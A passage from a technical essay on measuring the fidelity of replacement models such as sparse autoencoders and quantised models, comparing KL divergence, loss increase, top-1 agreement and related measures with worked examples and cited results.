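The error terms are computed for one prompt, so the local replacement model matches the original only on that prompt. To measure fidelity with the loss increase or the KL divergence, researchers have to remove the error terms and run the full replacement model. They can also perturb the same activation in the local replacement model and the original model and compare the effects. When Ameisen and colleagues did this, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction) of about 0.8, and the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers.

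### Memory and the top-token shortcut

The loss increase requires only one number per position from each model. A researcher testing fifty SAEs on one model can run the original once, save its log-probability for each true token, and reuse those values for every SAE. The KL divergence requires the original's whole distribution at each position, which takes far more space. In 32-bit precision, GPT-2's logits take up about 0.2 megabytes per position, so saving them for 5 million tokens would take a terabyte. Gemma 3's vocabulary has roughly 262,000 tokens, so a batch of 32 sequences of 128 tokens produces about 4.3 gigabytes of logits from each model.

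The simplest solution is to run the original model again for every replacement model and discard the logits after each batch, as in the procedure above. If a batch is still too large, the software can calculate the logits for a few hundred positions at a time.

The alternative is to keep only the most likely tokens. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* computes the KL divergence over the top 100 logits. Storing 100 probabilities and their token numbers takes under a kilobyte per position, but there are several ways to do the calculation, and they can disagree badly. Suppose the original model gives its top two tokens 0.6 and 0.3, leaving 0.1 for everything else, while the replacement gives them 0.4 and 0.2, leaving 0.4:

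| Method | Result in nats |
|---|---|
| Add up p × log(p/q) for the top two tokens only | 0.365 |
| Rescale both models' top-two probabilities to sum to 1, then compute the KL divergence | 0 |
| Treat all the other tokens as a single third token | 0.226 |

The second method gives a divergence of zero because the replacement lowered the probabilities of both top tokens by the same proportion, and rescaling them to sum to 1 removes that change. A softmax over only the top logits does the same rescaling. The first method overstates the divergence here because it leaves out a negative term. In other cases it can understate the divergence or give a negative value.

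The third method is the safest because its result can never exceed the full KL divergence, and it falls short only to the extent that the models divide the remaining probability differently among the other tokens. It requires one more number from each model, the total probability outside the list. For prompts like those in the agent-memory study, which lead the model towards a particular kind of answer, there may be so little probability outside the top 100 that the methods give nearly the same result. On open-ended web text, the shortcut is worth checking against the full calculation on a few batches.

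### Numerical precision

Many researchers run models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that saves memory but keeps only about two or three significant decimal digits. It rounds logits between 16 and 32 to the nearest 0.125. If the rounding errors in the two models are independent, the errors alone produce a KL divergence of about 0.001 nats when the prediction is spread over many tokens, and less when the model is confident. Their effects on the average loss increase largely cancel, because rounding raises the loss of both models by about the same amount.

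An error of 0.001 nats is negligible for most replacement models, but not for those with the best scores. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* reports average KL divergences between 0.0004 and 0.0026 nats from experiments run in bfloat16. If the logits also stayed in bfloat16, rounding could account for a noticeable part of the smaller values.

Converting the logits to 32-bit floats before the softmax prevents further loss of precision, but it can't restore digits the model has already rounded away. For very small divergences, the model's last matrix multiplication should produce 32-bit output. A log-softmax function is also safer than taking the logarithm of a softmax, because a tiny probability can round to zero and make the KL divergence infinite.

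### Sampling noise

The standard error of an average is how far it typically falls from the true mean because the sample is finite. For independent observations, it is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of observations. The loss increase has a larger standard error than the KL divergence on most text because it depends on which token happened to come next.

In the two-token context with p = (0.5, 0.5) and q = (0.8, 0.2), if each token follows half the time, the loss differences of −0.470 and +0.916 have a standard deviation of 0.693. Reducing the standard error of their mean to 0.01 therefore takes (0.693/0.01)², or about 4,800 tokens. The KL divergence is 0.223, computed from one position without sampling error.

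In real text, the KL divergence varies between contexts. Suppose the replacement model behaves as above in half of all contexts and matches the original perfectly in the rest. Both measures then average 0.111. The KL divergence is either 0.223 or 0, with a standard deviation of 0.111, so estimating its mean with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 120 positions. The loss increase takes about 2,500 because it varies within contexts as well as between them.

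Amini and colleagues' guarantee that the per-position KL divergence is no noisier than the loss increase applies when the text comes from p. On web text, the loss increase also varies because the replacement's changes can reduce the original model's errors in some contexts and increase them in others.

The difference matters more for better replacement models. When the logit errors are small and the text roughly follows p, the variance of a single loss difference is about twice the KL divergence. Estimating the loss increase to within 10% (one standard error) then requires at least 200/KL tokens. That is 20,000 tokens for a KL divergence of 0.01 nats and 200,000 for 0.001 nats. If loss increase is measured on only a few thousand tokens, the difference between two good SAEs may therefore be mostly noise.

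These figures treat positions as independent, but neighbouring tokens share a document and often a topic. One KL evaluation in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* covers 128 sequences of 512 tokens, or 65,536 positions. If the replacement model does badly on computer code, for instance, hundreds of positions in the same sequence may be affected. Averaging within each sequence first, then computing the standard error from the 128 averages, gives a more realistic estimate. Sequences from the same document should also be grouped together.

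### Means and percentiles

The mean is the standard summary, and the relationship between the two measures holds only for the mean. But a mean KL divergence of 0.05 nats could come from a divergence of 0.05 nats at every position, or from 5 nats at one position in a hundred and none elsewhere. The difference matters to someone using the replacement model to study a particular prompt. The median and the 95th and 99th percentiles of the per-position KL divergence are usually enough to distinguish the two cases.

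The same percentiles are much less useful for the loss increase. In the two-token context, the replacement model's predictions never change, yet the loss falls at half the positions and rises at the rest. A high 99th percentile might come from a context where the replacement model fails, or from an unlikely token in a context where it does fairly well. Averaging the loss differences within each document before taking percentiles removes some of this noise, but the percentiles then no longer identify individual positions.

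## When the loss is unchanged or lower but the predictions differ

A replacement model can have the same loss as the original, or a lower one, and still make quite different predictions. Some causes of this mostly affect single positions and average out over a long text, while others persist however much text a researcher uses.

### Probability moves among the wrong tokens

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the two models divide their probability among four cities:

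| Next token | p | q |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra (correct) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sydney | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Melbourne | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| Perth | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Both models give "Canberra" a probability of 0.5, so the loss increase is log(0.5/0.5) = 0, but the KL divergence is 0.728 nats. The original confuses Canberra with Sydney, while the replacement confuses it with Melbourne, so a researcher who used the replacement to find out why the original makes its error would be studying a different error.

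In his 2024 post on SAE reconstruction errors, Wes Gurnee (wesg) used this kind of case to argue against the loss recovered metric. If both models give the correct token the same probability but give the other tokens very different probabilities, loss recovered is 100% even though the reconstruction is poor.

The argument is right about a single position but weaker for an average. If the original is calibrated and gives its four options these same probabilities on a large number of questions, its second choice is correct on 40% of them, and the replacement's loss on those is higher by log(0.4/0.05), or 2.079 nats. On the 5% where the third choice is correct, the replacement's loss is lower by the same amount. The average increase is 0.35 × 2.079 = 0.728, the same as the KL divergence, so the swap would show up in the average loss over a long and varied text.

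More data doesn't help if the researcher has kept only prompts that the original model answers correctly, because the loss increase is then zero on every question of this kind.

### The replacement favours the correct token

Now suppose the replacement gives "Canberra" 0.7 and each of the other cities 0.1. The loss increase is log(0.5/0.7) = −0.336, so the replacement does better on this question than the original. But the KL divergence is 0.317 nats, mainly because "Sydney" has fallen from 0.4 to 0.1. The replacement mostly fails to reproduce the original's mistake, which is a defect if the researcher wants to explain that mistake.

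An SAE could plausibly do this by accident. It has a limited number of active features, so it leaves out part of each activation. Sometimes the missing part will have made "Sydney" likely, and on other questions it will have supported the right answer. If the original model is calibrated, the average loss increase over many questions with these probabilities would again equal the KL divergence, 0.317.

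### Gains and losses cancel across positions

The average change in loss can also be zero because the replacement does better at some positions and worse at others. Suppose there are two possible tokens at each of two positions, and the original gives the correct one a probability of 0.4 both times. The replacement gives it 0.8 at the first position and 0.2 at the second. The replacement's loss is 0.693 nats lower at the first position and 0.693 nats higher at the second, so the average change is zero. The KL divergence is 0.382 nats at the first position and 0.105 at the second, which averages 0.243.

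In *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues studied these differences in quantised models, which store weights at lower numerical precision to save memory. On Wikipedia text, they compared the log-probability of each correct token under a 16-bit model and four quantised versions. The differences looked roughly like symmetric noise. They argued that any amount of such noise leaves perplexity unchanged, and recommended reporting KL divergence alongside perplexity.

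That holds for noise added only to the log-probability of the correct token, but a model's probabilities must sum to 1. Random noise in the logits therefore raises the average loss, though by much less than it changes the loss on individual tokens.

So large gains and losses at individual positions are normal even for a good replacement. With a KL divergence of 0.01 nats on text that follows p, the per-token differences have a standard deviation of about 0.14 nats, fourteen times their mean. The loss increase and the KL divergence still match in that case. They differ only if there are more gains than the original's probabilities imply.

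Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, provide some of the few published figures that put the measures side by side. They spliced SAEs into eight layers of Llama-3-8B, one at a time, and evaluated each on web text. These are the last three layers they tested, with the first three measures in bits:

| Layer | KL divergence | Mean absolute change in log-probability of the correct token | Loss increase | Top-1 agreement |
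|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2.957 | 3.290 | 2.613 | 46.6% |
| 28 | 3.055 | 3.479 | 2.552 | 49.6% |
| 30 | 1.112 | 1.398 | 0.919 | 67.0% |

Between layers 24 and 28, the loss increase gets slightly smaller while the KL divergence gets slightly larger. The third column is larger than the fourth in every row, but the two would be equal if the replacement never improved on the original at any token. Part of that gap is an artefact, because Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal smoothed the losses but not the other columns. They averaged each prediction with a uniform distribution, which shrinks the differences. The replacements are also poor, with a third of the top tokens changed even at layer 30, so the table is weak evidence about replacements that stay close to the original.

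### The original model fits the text poorly

If the original predicts the evaluation text badly, a replacement can lower the loss by departing from it. Suppose an overconfident model gives a probability of 0.9 to one of two possible tokens, but that token follows only half the time. A replacement that gives it 0.8 lowers the expected loss by 0.288 nats, even though the KL divergence between the two models is only 0.037 nats. The drop would persist with more text of the same kind, because it is a real difference between the models on that text.

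Chat models are the obvious candidates. Nakkiran and colleagues and Kalai and colleagues found that preference tuning and reinforcement learning can make a well-calibrated model miscalibrated. Chat models can also be worse than their base models at predicting ordinary text. *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) reports losses on the Pile of 1.51 nats for Mistral-7B and 1.70 for its chat version, 2.29 and 2.99 for Qwen1.5 0.5B, and 2.11 and 3.13 for Gemma 2B.

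The base model's divergence from the data can't be negative, so these gaps of 0.19, 0.70 and 1.02 nats are lower bounds on the chat models' divergences from the data. A replacement therefore has at least that much room to lower the loss, but to do so it has to move the predictions closer to the data distribution. All six SAE splices into these chat models instead raised the loss on the Pile.

Kissane and colleagues found that, in Qwen's chat model, an SAE trained on the base model explained less of the activations' variance than one trained on the chat model (59% against 76%), yet raised the loss by less (0.24 nats against 0.43). Perhaps the base model's SAE moved the chat model's activations towards those of the base model, which predicts the Pile better. This is speculative, since they did not measure the KL divergence or test this explanation.

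The loss did fall when they used text that users might write. They took about 50 instructions from the Alpaca dataset and spliced SAEs into the chat models at the positions of the instruction:

| Chat model | SAE trained on | Original loss | Loss with SAE | Loss increase | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Chat model | 3.25 | 3.17 | −0.08 | 100.9% |
| Mistral-7B | Base model | 3.25 | 3.25 | 0.00 | 99.95% |
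| Qwen1.5 0.5B | Chat model | 4.20 | 6.55 | 2.35 | 78.3% |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | Base model | 4.20 | 3.69 | −0.51 | 104% |
| Gemma 2B | Chat model | 6.43 | 6.40 | −0.03 | 100.2% |
| Gemma 2B | Base model | 6.43 | 46.40 | 39.97 | −182% |

Three of the six splices lowered the loss, which put loss recovered above 100%. That is easy to misread as an excellent score. The SAE that lowered Qwen's loss by 0.51 nats explained only 55% of the variance in the activations. The base model's SAE left Mistral's loss unchanged to two decimal places while explaining 52%. When Kissane and colleagues spliced that same SAE into the positions of Mistral's own answers, the loss rose by 0.33 nats. (That figure probably overstates the KL divergence, because the answers always used the most likely token.)

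Fifty short instructions probably contain only about a thousand tokens, so the fall of 0.03 nats could easily be noise, though the fall of 0.51 is unlikely to be. Kissane and colleagues warn that losses on user prompts are hard to interpret, because instruction tuning does not train models to predict those prompts.

*Gemma Scope* gives the same explanation for a similar result. SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B sometimes lowered the chat version's loss on user prompts. On 1,024 of the chat model's own responses, they raised the loss by almost as little as SAEs trained on the chat model did. The researchers sampled those responses at a temperature of 1, so the loss increase on them is a reasonable estimate of the KL divergence, unlike the change in loss on the user prompts.

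Few other published splices have lowered the loss. *DLM-Scope* reports some that did at shallow layers, but in a different kind of language model. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the more usual increase. Splicing in an SAE raised the loss by 0.08 to 0.24 nats in nine models ranging from GPT-2 to Gemma 2 9B. A variant that restored the largest principal component of the activation also raised the loss in all nine. If a splice into a base model lowers the loss on ordinary web text, a bug is worth ruling out before considering other explanations.

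### Answer flips in quantised models

Interpretability papers seldom include enough per-token detail to show how often better predictions on some tokens offset worse ones on others. Much more evidence is available for quantised models, which are also altered copies meant to behave like the original.

Dutta and colleagues tested six quantisation schemes, mostly on Llama 2 and Yi chat models, and compared the quantised models' answers with the original models' on seven benchmarks. Accuracy stayed within 2% of the original's, but as many as 13.6% of the answers "flipped" from correct to incorrect or the reverse. This count excludes changes from one wrong answer to another, which would have raised it by a further 43% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions.

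Random damage can correct nearly as many answers as it spoils because models tend to be less confident in their wrong answers, so those change more easily. With one 4-bit scheme, Llama 2 70B changed 5.0% of its correct MMLU answers and 13.2% of its incorrect ones. If the original model got 600 of 1,000 four-option questions right, the quantised model would spoil 30 correct answers and change about 53 incorrect ones at these rates. If a third of those 53 changed to the right option, it would gain 18. Accuracy would fall by only 1.2 percentage points, although 48 answers would have switched between right and wrong.

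The KL divergence tracked the flips closely, with a rank correlation of 0.98 on MMLU, but it doesn't show whether the changes are improvements. In *Displacement Is Not Direction*, Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026) measured disagreement and change in score separately for 28 quantised versions of one Qwen model and 41 of Devstral, a coding model. They counted the prompts that only the quantised version got right and those that only the original got right. The first count minus the second, divided by the number of prompts, is the change in score, and the sum of the two counts is the amount of disagreement.

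Among the versions closest to the original, the KL divergence had a rank correlation with disagreement of 0.94 for Qwen and 0.55 for Devstral. Its correlation with the average benchmark score was 0.00 for Qwen and −0.24 for Devstral, neither statistically significant. The Qwen version with the best score had a KL divergence of 0.050, six times that of the version nearest the original. Perplexity predicted scores no better, so using the loss increase instead would not have helped.

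I would not read much into the exact correlations with score. The groups had only 17 and 16 models, and Nikolić and colleagues set the cutoff for "close" at a point where the correlation was not significant. They got similar results when they grouped models by benchmark score, but models chosen for their nearly equal scores have little variation in score to predict. Over the full range of models, including badly damaged ones, higher KL divergence did correlate with lower scores (−0.72 and −0.86).

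Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured changes in tokens rather than answers, in 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 models. The share of positions where the top token changed (1 minus top-1 agreement) grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The constant of proportionality varied about fourfold between models and texts, so at a KL divergence of 0.01 nats, between 1.3% and 5.7% of top tokens would change.

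Felicio also compares two ways of removing weights from Gemma 3 4B. Both produced a KL divergence of 0.10 nats on maths problems and changed nearly the same share of tokens, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8 points.

The algebra of the two measures is the same for any pair of models, so cancellation can also happen with sparse replacements. The rates are less likely to carry over. Felicio explains them by assuming that compression moves the logits roughly as random noise would, and warns against assuming this for other kinds of change. SAE errors may well violate that assumption, since Gurnee found that they do considerably more damage than random errors of the same size. Of the nine kinds of perturbation Felicio tested, only removing whole layers departed significantly from the common pattern, changing about 6% fewer top tokens than expected, and it is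 arguably the one most like a splice.

Most SAE splices are probably also too damaging for gains and losses to balance. Nikolić and colleagues' near-original groups extended only up to KL divergences of 0.064 and 0.027 nats. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, standard SAEs all increased the loss by more than 0.08, even with only one component replaced. The comparison is loose because the texts and models differ, but quantised models with that much divergence were mostly just worse than the originals. Balanced flips are more of a concern for the best replacements.

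### Checks that reveal each case

The per-token loss differences are already available from computing the loss increase. Averaging the rises and the falls separately, each over all positions, shows how much cancellation there is. Here are the results for the four examples above, with top-1 agreement and the KL divergence alongside:

| Example | Rises | Falls | Loss increase | Same top token? | KL divergence |
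|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney and Melbourne swapped | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes | 0.728 |
| "Canberra" raised to 0.7 | 0 | 0.336 | −0.336 | Yes | 0.317 |
| Gain at one position, loss at another | 0.347 | 0.347 | 0 | At neither position or one, see below | 0.243 |
| Overconfident original | 0.059 | 0.347 | −0.288 | Yes | 0.037 |

In the third example, the top token changes at the position where the correct token's probability rises from 0.4 to 0.8, and stays the same at the other position.

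Of these measures, only the KL divergence detects the swap of Sydney and Melbourne. Top-1 agreement misses it because "Canberra" is still the top prediction. It would detect a swap involving the original model's first choice, such as a confident wrong answer changing to a different wrong answer. Top-1 agreement is still worth reporting because a drop in agreement is easier to picture than a number of nats.

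Similar-sized rises and falls in loss don't show that anything is wrong, since good replacements have them too. It is more useful to compare the loss increase, which is the rises minus the falls, with the KL divergence on the same positions. If the loss increase is lower by more than sampling noise can explain, the replacement's changes happen to correct some of the original model's errors on that text.

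A researcher can test whether a poor match between model and text is responsible by repeating the measurement on text sampled from the original model's unmodified probabilities, where KL divergence and cross-entropy increase should agree apart from noise. For a chat model, running the base model on the original evaluation text can also help. If the base model's loss is much lower than the chat model's, as it was for Qwen and Gemma on the Pile, a replacement could lower the chat model's loss just by making it behave more like the base model.

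## How each measure treats low-probability tokens

At any position, almost every token in a model's vocabulary is very unlikely to come next. A replacement model can make an unlikely token a million times less likely, or raise its probability enough to make it a plausible next token. These two errors affect the KL divergence and the loss increase quite differently.

### What one token contributes

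Token i contributes p(i) log( p(i)/q(i) ) to KL(p||q), where p(i) is the original model's probability for the token and q(i) is the replacement model's. Because the log ratio is multiplied by p(i), halving a token's probability adds 0.069 nats if p(i) is 0.1, but only 0.000069 nats if p(i) is 0.0001.

The term is negative for any token whose probability rises, so the largest terms can be a misleading guide to what went wrong. A token that the replacement wrongly favours seems to lower the divergence, while the cost is spread over the tokens that lost probability. Adding q(i) − p(i) to each term fixes this. The additions sum to zero over the vocabulary, so the total stays the same, but each term

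p(i) log( p(i)/q(i) ) − p(i) + q(i)

is now zero when p(i) = q(i) and positive otherwise. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, use an equivalent sum to reduce rounding error. It is also the better version for listing the tokens responsible for a high divergence.

### A suppressed token

Suppose the original model gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the replacement gives it 10⁻⁹, with the difference spread over the other tokens in proportion to their original probabilities. The token's term in the KL divergence is 0.001 × log(10⁶) = 0.0138 nats. The other tokens' probabilities rise slightly, which subtracts 0.0010 nats, so the KL divergence is 0.0128 nats at every position where this happens.

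The loss rises by 13.8 nats when the token comes next and falls by 0.001 nats when it doesn't. If the text follows p, the token comes next once in a thousand times and the average increase is 0.0128 nats, the same as the KL divergence. But in a sample of 1,000 such positions, there is a 37% chance that the token never comes next, and the replacement would then look very slightly better than the original. Measuring the average increase to within 10% (one standard error) would take about 116,000 such positions.

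Reducing the token's probability by another factor of ten adds only 0.0023 nats to the KL divergence, but reducing it to exactly zero makes the divergence infinite. *On the Trade-off Between Information Loss and Generalization in Sparse Attention* (2026) gives this as a reason to avoid KL divergence when one of the distributions gives some outcomes zero probability. Softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero, so for language models an infinite value indicates rounding or truncation.

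A divergence of 0.0128 nats is easy to overlook in an average. Overlooking it is usually fine, but the difference could matter to someone studying rare behaviour. If the token begins a refusal, the original model refuses the request once in a thousand attempts and the replacement almost never does.

### An inflated token

Suppose the original model gives a token a probability of 10⁻⁶, and the replacement gives it 0.1 and scales every other token's probability by 0.9. The KL divergence is 0.105 nats, almost exactly log(1/0.9), and comes from the reduction in the other tokens' probabilities. The inflated token's own term is only −0.00001 nats.

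The loss increase is also 0.105 nats at nearly every position, because whichever token comes next has lost a tenth of its probability. The two measures agree here, with hardly any sampling noise.

Neither measure reflects how implausible the inflated token was. After "The capital of Australia is", the replacement might give the 0.1 to an unlikely city or to a fragment of HTML, and the KL divergence would be about the same. The reverse KL divergence, KL(q||p), does depend on this:

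| Original's probability for the token | KL divergence | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.071 | 0.144 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.105 | 1.06 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.105 | 2.44 |

A much milder change can produce the same KL divergence. If the original is evenly split between two tokens and the replacement splits them 72 to 28, the KL divergence is again 0.105 nats, but the reverse KL is only 0.098. Most researchers would consider this shift a modest error. But a replacement that gives a one-in-a-million token a 10% chance at every position would probably derail any text sampled from it, since the token has an 88% chance of appearing within 20 steps. A researcher tracing why the replacement assigns that token a higher probability would also be studying a mechanism that the original doesn't have, or at least doesn't use in that context.

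A low KL divergence limits how often the replacement can produce tokens to which the original assigns almost no probability. If the KL divergence at a position is k nats, the replacement can assign these tokens a combined probability of at most 1 − e⁻ᵏ. The same limit holds for averages over a text, so an average of 0.01 nats allows at most 1%, while 0.5 nats allows up to 39%.

### Reverse KL and other alternatives

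Three other measures are candidates. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each model with the average of the two, m = (p + q)/2, and takes the mean of KL(p||m) and KL(q||m). Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences |p(i) − q(i)|. Squared log-probability error is the average of (log p(i) − log q(i))² over the vocabulary, with every token weighted equally.

The table below compares the measures on the suppressed and inflated tokens, using a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The last column shows a less harmful change, in which the replacement halves the probabilities of the 25,000 least likely tokens, which together had a probability of only 0.001.

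| Measure | Token suppressed from 0.001 to 10⁻⁹ | Token inflated from 10⁻⁶ to 0.1 | Unlikely half of vocabulary halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.0128 | 0.105 | 0.0002 |
| Reverse KL | 0.0010 | 1.06 | 0.00015 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.00035 | 0.036 | 0.00004 |
| Total variation | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.0005 |
| Squared log-probability error | 0.004 | 0.014 | 0.24 |

Squared log-probability error is clearly a poor fit. It is 17 times larger for the change in the last column than for the inflated token, because it depends mostly on thousands of tokens that both models would almost never produce.

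Reverse KL is by far the most sensitive to the inflated token, but for the suppressed token it is only one-thirteenth of the KL divergence. This trade-off is well known in distillation, where a student model learns to match a teacher's predictions. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) explains that forward KL, which puts the teacher's distribution first, penalises a student for failing to cover that distribution, including its long tail. Reverse KL penalises the student for placing probability on tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability.

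*Balance Divergence for Knowledge Distillation* (2025) adds reverse KL to the training loss on the grounds that forward KL disregards extremely small teacher probabilities. This is true of individual tokens, since one with a probability of 10⁻⁶ hardly affects forward KL. But unlikely tokens may together hold several per cent of the probability, and forward KL would increase greatly if the replacement model lost all of it.

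In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), a student trained with forward KL had a cross-entropy of 2.42 nats on the data, against 2.70 for one trained with reverse KL. This fits the suppressed case, where reverse KL stays low even though the model gives almost no probability to a token that sometimes occurs. It is only one comparison, though, and students differ from their teachers far more than a good replacement model differs from its original.

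*Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) shows that reverse KL becomes equivalent to forward KL as the teacher's distribution becomes flat, so the choice between them matters less when the original model's predictions are spread out. The two are also nearly equal when the logit errors are small, because both are then about half the variance of the errors. A reverse KL several times the forward KL is therefore a warning that the replacement may have inflated some very unlikely tokens. Computing reverse KL takes no extra model runs.

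Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric and has a fixed maximum, which *AdaSD* (2025) gives as 1 with base-2 logarithms (0.693 nats). *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), which used it to compare predictions about simulated agents, found KL estimates more variable because they are highly sensitive to outcomes to which one distribution assigns very low probability. Mixing in a little uniform probability would have made the estimates less variable, but the amount would have been arbitrary. In interpretability, *Circuit Compositions* (2024) scores circuits with a normalised Jensen–Shannon divergence because KL has no upper limit and is hard to compare across tasks.

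Jensen–Shannon divergence has this stability because it is less sensitive to suppressed tokens. In the table, its value for the suppressed token is 37 times smaller than the KL divergence, and it would barely change if the replacement's probability for that token fell to zero. It also doesn't solve the problem with the inflated token, because it stays at about 0.036 nats however implausible that token was.

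Total variation is the easiest measure to explain. A value of 0.1 means that no set of tokens gains or loses more than 0.1 of the total probability. But total variation treats a fall in a token's probability from 0.101 to 0.1 the same as a fall from 0.001 to nearly zero.

### Cutting off the tail

Some evaluations save memory by keeping only each model's most likely tokens, as the agent-memory study did with the top 100. Nikolić and colleagues also defend this on principle, arguing that text generators usually sample from a few top tokens, so disagreement about the rest doesn't affect what the model would write.

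A token can be in the original model's tail but not in the replacement's. In the inflated case, rescaling both models' probabilities over the original's top tokens gives a KL divergence of zero, as in the earlier two-token example.

To avoid this, Nikolić and colleagues rescale each model's probabilities over its own top tokens. If one of the original's top tokens is missing from the replacement's list, they set its log-probability under the replacement to −10. In the inflated case, the new token enters the replacement's list and the result is close to the correct 0.105 nats. In the suppressed case, if the token was in the original's list, its contribution falls from 0.0138 to 0.0031 nats. A log-probability of −10 is a probability of about 0.000045, so a missing token with a lower probability than that under the original would reduce the total.

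In *Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation*, Huang and Wei (2026) trained students on a reverse KL that left out the tail by rescaling over the teacher's 16 most likely tokens. In all three pairs of models, the student's probability on tokens outside that list rose steadily. Among checkpoints from one run, accuracy on maths problems fell from above 70% to below 20% as that probability rose from near zero to about 70%. An evaluation with the same rescaling would miss this change, though it wouldn't push the model towards it as training does.

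Their solution was to treat all the remaining tokens as a single "tail token", the method recommended earlier for KL divergence. They prove that the shortfall from the full reverse KL is the student's tail probability multiplied by the reverse KL within the tail. For forward KL, the multiplier is the original model's tail probability instead, which makes the method safer. Suppose the original's top 100 tokens hold 99% of its probability in the inflated case:

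| | With one tail token | Full vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.080 | 0.105 |
| Reverse KL | 0.17 | 1.06 |

The tail token preserves about three-quarters of the KL divergence but only a sixth of the reverse KL. *MoL for LLMs* (2025) uses reverse KL in this form for training, with 31 separate tokens from a vocabulary of more than 150,000. Without the full vocabulary, reverse KL loses most of its advantage as a measure of fidelity.

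*Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) considers spreading the leftover probability evenly over the unlisted tokens when estimating a related quantity. This wouldn't help with KL divergence. It would give the same result as treating the unlisted tokens as a single tail token, because the ratio between the two models' probabilities would be the same for each of them.

### Rounding

Low numerical precision can cut off the tail without anyone intending it. The 16-bit format FP16 can't represent positive numbers much below 6 × 10⁻⁸, so the suppressed token's 10⁻⁹ would round to zero. (Bfloat16 has a much wider range.)

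Yang and colleagues tested quantised versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 16,384 tokens of Wikipedia text and found that about 38% of the FP16 softmax probabilities rounded to zero. As a result, one of PyTorch's KL functions returned infinity for at least 97% of positions with the two 8-bit models. PyTorch's other KL function, `kl_div`, understated the average divergence by 19.0% for one 8-bit model and 4.4% for the other, and gave negative values at 30% and 12% of positions, respectively.

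Setting negative values to zero, the usual advice, hides them but leaves the other errors in place. Correcting the arithmetic inside `kl_div` still left more than 96% of positions off by at least 1%, because the softmax had already rounded the probabilities. Computing the divergence directly from the logits with a more stable formula matched the high-precision reference at every position.

Even 32-bit precision can give inaccurate KL divergences when the true value is tiny. Yang and colleagues removed connections from GPT-2 models one at a time and scored each connection by the KL divergence its removal caused. In three experiments, between 19% and 59% of the scores were negative or more than 10% off. The errors were in scores below about 10⁻⁶ nats and did not change the top 1,000 connections. Average divergences for replacement models are usually thousands of times larger than 10⁻⁶ nats,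 so 32-bit log-softmax should be adequate for computing them.

Rounding inside the model is the more serious limit. When Yang and colleagues ran the same model in two ways in bfloat16, once reusing saved attention values and once processing the whole text together, the outputs differed by 0.0011 nats. They describe their bfloat16 results as exploratory, but the figure is close to the earlier estimate for rounded logits and supports the same caution about the very small divergences in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*

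### Confident predictions

KL divergence also behaves awkwardly when the original model is nearly certain. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the replacement lowers the logit of the first:

| Logit lowered by | KL if the original gives 0.999 and 0.001 | KL if the original gives 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0044 | 0.434 |
| 7 | 0.733 | 2.81 |
| 10 | 3.13 | 4.31 |

A logit error of 2 produces about a hundred times less KL divergence for the confident prediction than for the even split. Increasing the error from 2 to 7 multiplies the KL divergence by 168 for the confident prediction and by 6.5 for the even split. In the confident case, the original model's two logits are 6.9 apart, so the prediction changes little until the error approaches 6.9 and flips once the error exceeds it.

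The result is also sensitive to exactly how confident the original is. With an error of 7, the KL divergence is 2.41 nats if the original gives the first token a probability of 0.99, 0.73 if it gives 0.999, and 0.10 if it gives 0.9999. On text with many near-certain tokens, the average can therefore depend on a few positions where the replacement's error was large enough to change the prediction.

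Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, report a similar problem with a different use of KL divergence. To test whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answer, they compared the model's answer distribution with and without the answer's direct access to the prompt. A large divergence was supposed to mean that the model was using information from the prompt that its reasoning left out.

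In a model trained to repair code, whose answers had become almost deterministic, KL divergence depended strongly on the entropy of the answer distribution but didn't simply rise or fall with it. A gradient-based measure varied more smoothly. Jia and colleagues suggest that the large KL values partly reflected the instability of comparing sharply peaked distributions.

Their experiment blocked attention and used no sparse components, so it isn't direct evidence about replacement models. But the arithmetic in the table applies to any pair of distributions, so there is reason to expect some dependence on entropy in replacement models too. Grouping positions by the entropy of the original model's predictions would show whether a difference between two replacements, or between two texts, comes mainly from low-entropy positions.

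### Are small differences worth explaining?

In his post on SAE errors, Gurnee argued that a faithful reconstruction should preserve all token probabilities. A commenter doubted that SAEs need to be that faithful. The commenter thought that if the original gives the correct token a much higher probability than the replacement does, the difference is probably behaviour worth explaining, but that differences on other tokens might just be noise better ignored. The commenter was torn, and agreed that cases where the original is confidently wrong and the replacement is wrong in a different way might also be worth explaining.

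Gurnee replied that KL divergence is a good compromise because it mostly ignores changes to tokens to which the original model assigned low probability. He contrasted it with squared error on log-probabilities. He also said the objection showed the need for a good baseline to establish how much divergence counts as noise.

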